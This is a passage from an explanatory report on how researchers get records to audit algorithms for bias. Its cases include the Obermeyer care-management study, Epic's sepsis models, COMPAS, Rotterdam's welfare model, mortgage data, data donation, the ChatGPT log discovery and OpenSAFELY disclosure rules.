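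| Expert determination | Whatever the expert requires | A statistical expert | Depends on which dates and places remain |

Race is not on either list of identifiers, so a hospital that recorded it can leave it in. Where race is missing, researchers cannot estimate it from the released data with BISG, because both lists require the removal of surnames and street addresses. HHS confirms that a contractor may prepare a limited data set, for example by converting addresses into counties. By the same reasoning, a contractor could run BISG before the hospital releases the data and pass on only the probabilities. The contractor should round them, since an unusual surname on a particular street could otherwise produce a number that identifies one family.

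### Choosing a route for a deterioration alert

Suppose a hospital uses software that warns staff when a patient is about to deteriorate, and a team of researchers wants to know whether it misses more Black patients than white patients. The measure they need is

$$\text{miss rate}_a = \frac{\text{patients in group } a \text{ who deteriorated with no earlier alert}}{\text{patients in group } a \text{ who deteriorated}}$$

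Comparing the software's miss rates by race requires each patient's race and the times of both the alert and the deterioration. Suppose 400 white patients and 100 Black patients deteriorated in a year, and the software issued an alert at some point for 75% of each group. Without the times, the miss rate appears to be 25% for both groups. But if 20 of the 300 alerts for white patients and 15 of the 75 alerts for Black patients came too late, counting those as misses raises the rates to 30% and 40%.

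One year of records would not be enough to confirm this 10-point gap, because the margin of error is about 10.6 points. With four white patients for every Black patient, researchers would need about 230 Black patients who deteriorated, or more than two years of records, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. They can count the patients before they apply. According to guidance from UCI Health, a Californian hospital system, HIPAA lets researchers use records to prepare a study as long as they don't remove protected information from the site.

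A limited data set suits this study best. It can include race and exact times, and the dates would let the team check whether the gap changed when the hospital updated the software. Safe Harbor data could also work if the hospital replaced each time with the number of minutes since admission, because a length of time is not a date. The team would then need to request a column for the software version, because it would know only the year of each stay. Expert determination could preserve more of the timing, but someone has to find and usually pay the expert.

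Authorisation would not work here, because some of the patients who deteriorated have died and others may be too ill to sign. The team would need a waiver if it also wanted to count deaths after discharge. Matching patients to death records requires names or similar identifiers, and a data use agreement forbids the recipient from identifying anyone. Alternatively, the hospital could do the matching itself and add a column to the data showing death within 30 days.

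Whichever route the team uses, staff responses to alerts can distort the measured miss rate. If staff respond to an alert in time, the patient may never deteriorate and so never enter the calculation. If staff respond faster to alerts about white patients, the calculation leaves out more of the software's successes with those patients, and its miss rate for them looks worse than it is. The team should therefore also request records of what staff did after each alert.

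### Racial bias in a care management algorithm

The landmark study in this field, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), used records from a customer of the company whose commercial software it examined. Hospitals and insurers use the software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the US each year.

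The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the software. The hospital gave them the risk scores and the insurance data used to calculate them, which the researchers linked to diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. A review board approved the study. The researchers contacted the software's manufacturer only after finishing the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. They were independent of the manufacturer, but three of the four held posts at Boston teaching hospitals, so they had better connections to hospitals than most outsiders do.

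The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all enrolled in primary care between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected system by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

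The software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, without using race, and treated that cost as a measure of need. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The software predicted these lower costs accurately, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including transport, competing demands from work, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

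The researchers found the bias only when they linked each person's score to clinical records of their health. Less complete data would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, so comparing selection rates would have suggested that selection favoured them. Comparing scores with later costs would have suggested no bias, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

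When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patient records. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed what the software predicted, from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. That cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, which is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias. The test recalculated scores on existing records, so it didn't measure how many more Black patients later got help. The researchers could not publish the patient records, so they released their code and an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties.

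### Testing Epic's sepsis model

A hospital's own researchers can also use its records to check a vendor's product. Epic Systems, a large US medical records software company, sells a model that warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model when researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with patients' outcomes. The university's hospital was an Epic customer.

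Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, analysed 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that at the alert threshold the team tested, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

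Much of the difference came from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed alerts that came after clinicians had acted, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, which reduces false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it cannot change the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Later tests support the Michigan result, and *A Systematic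 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the combined AUC at 0.65.

The 2021 study was about overall accuracy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model and also checked for disparities. It used 227,091 hospital encounters from four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, just after each had started using the new model. Each system's review board approved the study and waived consent. The sites ran the analysis separately and combined only the results, so patient data never left any site.

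The new model was better than the old one everywhere, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it still produced three to seven false alarms for every correct one. The researchers also compared its accuracy across patient groups by age, sex, and self-reported race and ethnicity. Accuracy closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major deviations.

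That is encouraging, but the audit compared AUCs, not miss rates. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups yet miss more people in one of them, if that group's scores are lower overall and the alert threshold is the same for both. The definition of sepsis also required clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so if staff and software both missed sepsis in a Black patient, the study did not count it as a case. Following Epic's guidance, the audit also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. These made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If one group waits longer for blood tests, the exclusion removes more of that group's cases.

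The evidence is also much stronger at some sites than at others. Emory, in Georgia, had 1,074 sepsis encounters among Black patients, while the Oregon site had 53. If the true miss rate were 40%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points at Emory and 13 in Oregon.

### Small groups, single hospitals and slow approvals

Even a hospital that shares freely may have too few patients to show whether a model works equally well for different groups. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit. The model caught 83% of critical events among white patients and 57% among Black patients, so its miss rate was about two and a half times as high for Black patients. The paper reports that the model "exhibited fairness" because the gap was not statistically significant (P = .07). But the 95% confidence interval for Black patients ran from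 33% to 81%, which suggests that they had only about 16 events. Detecting a gap this large with 80% power would take about 45 events in each group. The data are compatible with anything from no gap to a very large one, so the unit needs more records to judge whether the model is fair.

Small groups can also make a model look better than it is. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* found that a model of opioid use after surgery seemed substantially more accurate for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample. The difference shrank after the researchers matched Black and white patients with similar characteristics.

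Pooling records from several hospitals gives researchers more patients, but it can mislead in the same way as merging the lender's small and large loans. Epic's second sepsis model did best at the Ohio and Georgia sites, where 43% and 66% of encounters involved Black patients, and worst in Michigan, where 15% did. Pooling would therefore tend to make the model look better for Black patients, so researchers should compare groups within each hospital first.

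A finding at one hospital also may not apply to another. Epic's first model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals can fine-tune the second version on their own patients' data, as all four sites did, so two hospitals may run different models under the same name. In the 2026 study, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another.

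Vendor contracts can block a study that HIPAA allows. A hospital may have agreed to keep the software's scores, documentation or formula confidential, or to let the vendor review publications. Obermeyer and colleagues weren't bound by such terms, but other researchers should ask about them before designing a study, because a review board's approval doesn't override a contract. Even if the formula must stay secret, the hospital might still be able to share its alerts and patient outcomes, which are enough to calculate a miss rate.

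Researchers with no hospital partner can use shared repositories. PhysioNet, run from MIT, hosts MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The records include race and detailed measurements, with dates shifted to protect patients but the intervals between events preserved. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* used MIMIC-IV to audit a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. The model's predicted risks for Black patients were off by about 2.4 percentage points on average, so the researchers recommended adjusting it before use. They had built this model themselves, but repositories mostly hold records of care, not the scores of commercial software. Researchers therefore can't use them to establish how a commercial product scored patients unless they have its formula and can run it again.

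Repositories can be slow to grant access too. In June 2026, PhysioNet warned of "significant delays" because of staffing changes (*Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026). It asks applicants for a report of their research ethics training, a reference who replies promptly, and an institutional or educational email address, which a freelance journalist may not have. A study at several hospitals may also need approval from a review board at each one, as the 2026 sepsis study did.

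Some people who have suitable data don't look for disparities. According to *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a review of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery found that only five reported any analysis of equity.

### What non-discrimination rules require of hospitals

Hospitals have a legal reason to check whether their AI tools discriminate. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that this covers any provider that takes payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), include a section on "patient care decision support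 tools". The term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper checklist to an AI system.

Hospitals must not discriminate through their use of these tools. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. These duties still apply. A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS also noted in a letter about AI that other civil rights laws, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, may apply to the same tools.

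The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, while the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found came from what the software predicted. On a plain reading, the duty would still have covered that software because it used age and sex, and a hospital using it would have had to reduce the risk of discrimination of any kind. A hospital that searched only for tools using race would have missed the software. Clinical models commonly use age, so the rule probably covers most of them. The duty to identify and mitigate would not apply to a tool that used none of the listed characteristics, but the general ban on discrimination would.

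The Section 1557 rule doesn't specify what counts as reasonable efforts. It does not expressly require a hospital to calculate miss rates by race, publish them or let outside researchers do so. HHS's civil rights office can request information from a hospital. If the hospital fails to provide it, the office can find the hospital in breach and start proceedings that may end its federal funding. A researcher can point out to a hospital that an independent study would help it meet its duties under Section 1557, but cannot use the rule to demand the records.

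## Using public records, court disclosure and data from the people affected

If a hospital or lender refuses to share its records, researchers can sometimes get data without its consent. Public bodies must answer requests for the records they hold, US mortgage lenders must publish data on their applicants, individuals can demand their own data, and courts can order a company to hand over evidence.

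### ProPublica's COMPAS analysis

Freedom of information laws let people ask a public body for its records. The body must release them unless an exemption applies, and the usual exemptions protect personal privacy and trade secrets. If the body refuses, the requester can appeal. These laws rarely cover private lenders or employers, but they cover a sheriff or a city that uses commercial software.

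COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the newsroom tested it in 2016. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial, and was subject to strong open-records laws. In response to their records request, the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial.

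To measure errors, the reporters also needed to know who reoffended. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They used jail and prison records to account for time people had spent locked up, and took each person's race from the sheriff's files. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. Misspelt names and wrong birth dates caused false matches in about 3.75% of a random sample of 400.

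They treated medium and high scores (5 to 10) as a prediction that someone would reoffend:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

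ProPublica concluded from the error rates in the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the third row and replied that a given prediction was about equally reliable for both groups.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the score is imperfect. The false positive rate (FPR, the first row) depends on the false negative rate (FNR, the second row), the positive predictive value (PPV, the third row) and the share $p$ of the group that reoffends:

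$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In this data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. More records would not have resolved this dispute, because it is about which kind of equality matters. I think the first row matters more when a high score can keep someone in jail, since it describes people who would not have reoffended. But it doesn't show that the software treats two people with the same history differently, and it measures reoffending by arrests, which also reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest.

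Three years after ProPublica published its COMPAS data, the economist Barenstein found a mistake in it (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). The reporters had meant to include only people whom they could follow for two years, but they dropped more recent cases only if the person had not reoffended. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders and raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate did not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate barely changed, so the racial gap in errors remained. But the mistake affected the many academic papers that reused the file to study how often defendants reoffend or how reliable a high score is.

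Publication also reduced the privacy of the people in the file. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* notes that the dataset names them. If a court later seals someone's record, copies of the file will still link that person's name to an arrest and a risk score. Researchers don't need the names to test a fairness formula.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

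Reporters trying to examine welfare fraud algorithms in Europe had a harder time. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, says it made more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries and appealed in almost all of them. Rotterdam was the only city to provide its model, after a year of negotiations, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

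From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes by searching their homes. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city gave reporters the model's source code, the list of variables, internal evaluations and eventually the model itself, but refused on privacy grounds to release the records it had used to train the model.

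The city sent charts of each variable instead of the training records. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the reporters opened the source code of the file containing the charts and found the records there. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. The reporters moved it to a secure location, took legal advice, and decided to keep it until publication, citing the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. These exemptions vary between countries, so other researchers may not be able to do the same. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but someone who knew a recipient well could probably have recognised that person from the 315 facts in their row.

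The reporters scored everyone in the data twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and left everything else unchanged. The model was 1.25 times as likely to put people in the high-risk group when they were scored as women. In the same kind of test, it flagged people about 2.2 times as often when they were scored as having poor Dutch as when they were scored as having good Dutch. This method resembles a test with invented pairs of applicants, except that each pair starts from a real person's record.

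The records were much less useful for measuring how the city's actual decisions differed between groups. In the training data, women were over-represented among high scorers even without the switch. In artificial data the reporters generated to resemble it, men were slightly more likely to be flagged. Neither dataset was a fair sample of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The city had chosen whom to investigate partly through tip-offs and campaigns against particular groups, and this affected whose records it used for training.

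The reporters also never learned which people in the data had committed fraud, so they could not calculate error rates. The city could have reduced this problem without releasing anyone's record by publishing how many people it investigated, and how many it found had broken a rule, for each sex and age band. Rotterdam had written code to test whether its model flagged some groups too often, but told Lighthouse Reports that it never ran the code. The city said it suspended the model in 2021 because other internal checks had found bias that it could not remove.

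### US mortgage disclosure data

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report data on their lending every year, whereas a records request usually produces one batch of data from one agency. The public HMDA data has a row for every reported application, including refusals, while New York City requires employers to publish summary figures from audits of their hiring software. A row usually gives the lender, the decision, the applicant's income, race, ethnicity and sex, and the census tract of the property.

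The rows contain no names, but county property records often list the borrower, lender, amount and date of a mortgage, so an exact date and amount would often be enough to identify an applicant whose loan went through. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator in charge of the data, therefore weighs each field's risk to applicants' privacy against its benefit to the public. It considers whether the field helps to identify someone and whether it would reveal something sensitive about a person already identified.

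Under the policy the CFPB adopted in 2018, the public file leaves out property addresses, application and decision dates, credit scores, and the results of automated underwriting systems, the software that recommends whether to approve a loan. The underwriting results would matter most to someone auditing the software rather than the lender's staff. The CFPB also groups ages into bands and replaces each loan amount with the midpoint of a $10,000 range.

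The missing credit scores make it hard to interpret any gap. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with high scores and 50% of those with low scores, whatever their group. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B have high scores, the approval rates will differ by

$$(0.90 - 0.50) \times (0.80 - 0.60) = 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points, even though the lender treats people with the same score alike. A researcher who finds a 10-point gap in the public data could use published figures on credit scores to estimate how much of it the scores explain. But those figures describe the general population, and this lender's applicants may be different.

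In 2021, reporters at The Markup used public mortgage data to compare applicants with similar finances and found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white ones. Trade groups for lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the reporters couldn't obtain. Three Federal Reserve economists, Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, later analysed the confidential version of the data. They concluded that observable risk factors, including credit scores, explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. This is good evidence that the public data exaggerates unequal treatment by lenders, but it doesn't rule out earlier discrimination that lowered applicants' scores.

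HMDA data is also incomplete. People who apply online can decline to state their race, and people whom a lender discourages from applying never appear. The data doesn't record repayment, so researchers can use it to compare selection rates but not error rates.

The reporting duty remained in force in 2026. Lenders had until 2 March to submit their data, according to RegReport's *CFPB ends silence; provides ‘tips, reminders’ for 2026 HMDA filings* (2026), and the CFPB set the exemption threshold for banks at $59 million in assets. The CFPB also has a rule to create a comparable dataset on small business loans, but it narrowed that rule in May 2026, and lenders don't have to comply until January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026).

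### Pooling people's own data

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation must normally reply within a month, free of charge, but can take two more months if the request is complex. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions, as CK did with Dun & Bradstreet. A separate right to data portability gives people a machine-readable copy of data they provided, but it is less useful for audits because it generally doesn't cover scores the organisation calculated.

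People can request their own files and give copies to a researcher, a practice known as data donation. With files from many people, the researcher can look for gaps between groups, which a single file can't reveal. The donors' consent can provide a legal basis for the research. Donors can also tell the researcher their sex or ethnic origin, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate these from names.

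Uber drivers in the UK, which kept the right of access after leaving the EU, have done this on a large scale. *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes a study led by Reuben Binns and Jake Stein of the university with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain data collected about them at work. The drivers obtained their records from Uber and shared them with the researchers, which produced a sample of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

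The researchers compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which software sets fares and drivers' pay in real time. They measured working time by Uber's definition and by an employment tribunal's, which also counts time spent waiting for a job. Average hourly pay, before fuel, insurance and car costs, fell about 14% after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06, according to Morning Star's *Uber's 'dynamic pricing' slashes driver wages, study finds*. Uber's share of fares rose, drivers waited longer for jobs, and their pay became less predictable and more unequal. Uber rejected the study, as TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported.

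The number of drivers matters more than the large number of trips, and these drivers volunteered. Following the same people over time removes fixed differences between them, such as which city they work in, but the drivers whose pay fell most may still have been the keenest to take part. That would make the average fall look too large. Uber could test this by publishing the same averages for all its drivers.

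Self-selection can do even more damage when researchers compare groups. Suppose half the women and half the men on a platform earn £16 an hour and the rest earn £24, so both groups average £20. Among men, 2% of low earners and 2% of high earners donate their data. Among women, perhaps because a campaign about unequal pay has reached those who feel underpaid, 3% of low earners and 1% of high earners do. Men in the sample still average £20, but women average

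$$0.75 \times 16 + 0.25 \times 24 = £18$$

The researcher sees a £2 pay gap that doesn't exist. Recruiting ten times as many drivers in the same way would shrink the margin of error and make the false result look more certain. If men had volunteered at the same rates as women at each level of earnings, both averages would be £18. The sample would understate both groups' average pay but correctly show no gap. Researchers should therefore recruit every group in the same way, ideally before telling people what they expect to find. If another source gives the true distribution of earnings in each group, they can also reweight the sample to match it.

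Donated files may contain information about people who never agreed to take part. A driver's trip history, for example, includes places where passengers live or receive medical care. Companies can withhold parts of a file to protect other people, and researchers can ask donors to remove exact locations before sharing the file. Access requests are also slow to organise, and some projects that collected donations through browser add-ons closed under pressure from platforms.

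The law may also become less favourable to access requests. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient could get a first copy of his medical records for free without giving a reason, even if he wanted them for a malpractice claim. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. If the final law includes this, companies might try to use it to refuse requests made as part of research campaigns.

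### Court disclosure and the ChatGPT logs

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case. When the evidence is private or commercially sensitive, the judge can issue a protective order, which restricts who may see it and how they may use it. An order might allow only lawyers and approved experts to read certain files, forbid them to use the files outside the case, and require them to return or destroy the files afterwards.

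The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and a New York court later combined its case with others. The Times and other news organisations wanted to examine people's conversations with ChatGPT to see how often it reproduced their articles. The Times first sought 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later objected to handing over all 20 million and proposed to search them and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' work.

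On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It also said the news organisations conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. But the news organisations needed the unrelated conversations to calculate how common copying was, and OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on what people normally use ChatGPT for. An auditor also needs unremarkable records to calculate how common a problem is.

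Judge Wang declined to reconsider her orders in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld them on 5 January 2026. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), three safeguards counted in favour of disclosure: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order would cover it. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Judge Stein also upheld the rejection of OpenAI's search-only alternative.

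That is the latest ruling on whether OpenAI must produce the logs, but the dispute continues. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). No decision on that request seems to have been reported. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

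The January ruling does not give researchers access to the conversations. The court approved disclosure to particular parties for one case, and it found the privacy risk acceptable partly because of the protective order. Conversations can identify people even without names, so a file that is safe enough for a few lawyers under court supervision may not be safe to share with a university, let alone publish. The US Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) that a court can even forbid a newspaper to publish what it learns through discovery in a lawsuit to which it is a party.

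A researcher also can't sue just to obtain data, because a plaintiff needs a legal claim of their own. The cost would deter most people who have a claim. The Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Evidence selected for a lawsuit may also be poorly suited to research on a different question. The ChatGPT sample could help measure copying, but it wasn't selected for comparing women with men, and de-identification may remove the information needed to tell which users were women and which were men.

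Discovery is more promising when the lawsuit concerns discrimination. In Mobley v. Workday, for instance, the applicants' experts could request scores, decisions and ages and calculate directly how outcomes differ by age. Other researchers could then read any figures included in public filings or testimony, but the analysis may stay confidential if the parties settle first.

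## Analysing records in a secure environment and checking that they are complete

In the ChatGPT case, a judge relied on a protective order to stop lawyers from misusing people's conversations. Hospitals, statistical agencies and platforms can also use technology to limit what researchers do with records. The name "secure enclave" is used for two different technologies. One is the secure research environment, the kind of workspace that EU coordinators can require vetted researchers to use. The records stay there, which guards against careless or dishonest researchers and against anyone who steals a researcher's laptop. The other is the hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs known code on data the machine's owner cannot read. It guards against whoever runs the computer, so it suits two parties who each hold data they don't want the other to see. Neither technology checks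 whether the operator supplied the right records, so researchers must check that separately.

### The Five Safes

Many secure research environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It breaks a decision about access into five questions:

1. Safe projects: is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data?
2. Safe people: do the researchers have the training and the incentives to use it properly?
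3. Safe settings: does the workspace prevent anyone from copying or removing it?
4. Safe data: does it contain no more identifying detail than the project needs?
5. Safe outputs: could the published results reveal anything about one person?

Strong controls in one area can make up for weaker ones in another. Trained researchers in a locked room may work with detailed records, while a public download has to contain much less detail because anyone can use it anywhere.

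### A project in OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY, an environment built on the Five Safes, covers the GP records of more than 99% of people in England, according to the paper *OpenSAFELY*. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute developed it, and NHS England is the data controller. Researchers could at first use it only to study COVID-19, but the Bennett Institute invited applications on other subjects from February 2026 (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

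Suppose GPs use software that flags patients at high risk of a stroke, and the GP records include the flags. A team wants to know whether the software misses more people in group B than in group A. The team applies to NHS England, and the Bennett Institute checks that the application is complete and feasible before NHS England decides. The team then writes its code using dummy data, which has the same columns as the real records but random contents.

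The team has to publish its code online before the code can run on real records, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). The system runs the code automatically, and a public dashboard shows who requested each job and when. This should make it harder for a team to try twenty comparisons and report only the most striking one.

The team can view the resulting tables inside the environment but never sees a patient's record. It checks the tables for anything that might identify someone, then asks for the tables to be released. Two trained checkers review every request, and OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* forbids results that could identify patients, doctors, individual practices or local authorities. So the team could report that the software misses more people in group B across England, but not which practices have the largest gap. Most requests take less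 than seven days and most checks take less than 30 minutes, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

### A table that the checkers would reject

Suppose the team asks to release this table of patients who had a stroke that the software had not predicted:

| Age | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40–59 | 46 | 3 |
| 60–79 | 112 | 14 |
| 80 and over | 71 | 12 |
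| Total | 229 | 29 |

The checkers would reject the table because one cell contains only three people. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove any statistic that describes seven or fewer patients, or to combine it with others. If the team blanked out only the 3, a reader could recover it by subtracting 14 and 12 from the total of 29. The team could recalculate the total without the missing cell, but merging the first two rows would lose less information. The merged row would show 158 for group A and 17 for group B.

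OpenSAFELY also recommends rounding. Its *Updated output checking processes* explains that the old rule removed counts up to five and rounded the rest to the nearest five, so a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. The new rule keeps only counts of 8 or more, so a published 10 could mean anything from 8 to 12. Other environments set different limits. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the rules of a British environment for long-term health studies, bars counts below ten, including zero. A zero can be revealing because it applies to everyone in the group.

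OpenSAFELY has found that rounding barely affects most studies, because they include so many patients, but it can matter for small groups. If the software missed 17 of the 40 people under 80 in group B who had a stroke, rounding 17 to 15 would lower the miss rate from 42.5% to 37.5%. If it missed 158 of 400 in group A, rounding would raise that rate from 39.5% to 40%, so the software would wrongly appear to work better for group B in the published figures. The margin of error for 40 people is about 15 percentage points anyway, so the team would need more patients even without rounding.

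### Whether researchers should see the records

In the US, approved researchers can analyse confidential government data in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which are secure rooms mostly at universities. The researchers pass a background check, swear to keep the data confidential for life, and then work directly with individual records. Officials check their results before release. Many British secure environments also let researchers see individual records, usually through a remote desktop.

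Seeing the records makes it easier to notice mistakes, such as the withdrawn applications that the lender counted as refusals. A researcher who can only send code has to think of counting the applications by status without seeing them, and random dummy data doesn't show that this is necessary. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that synthetic data can miss the patterns of real disparities and so mislead auditors. It recommends combining public statistics and remote analysis tools with secure access to complete, detailed data.

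Sending code exposes patients to less risk, because a researcher cannot look up a neighbour or remember an unusual case. If the code is public, others can also check the method. This seems better for records that many people have already studied, such as GP data. For the logs of an unfamiliar commercial system, it would be safer if at least one independent person could look at some rows.

### Approval times and costs

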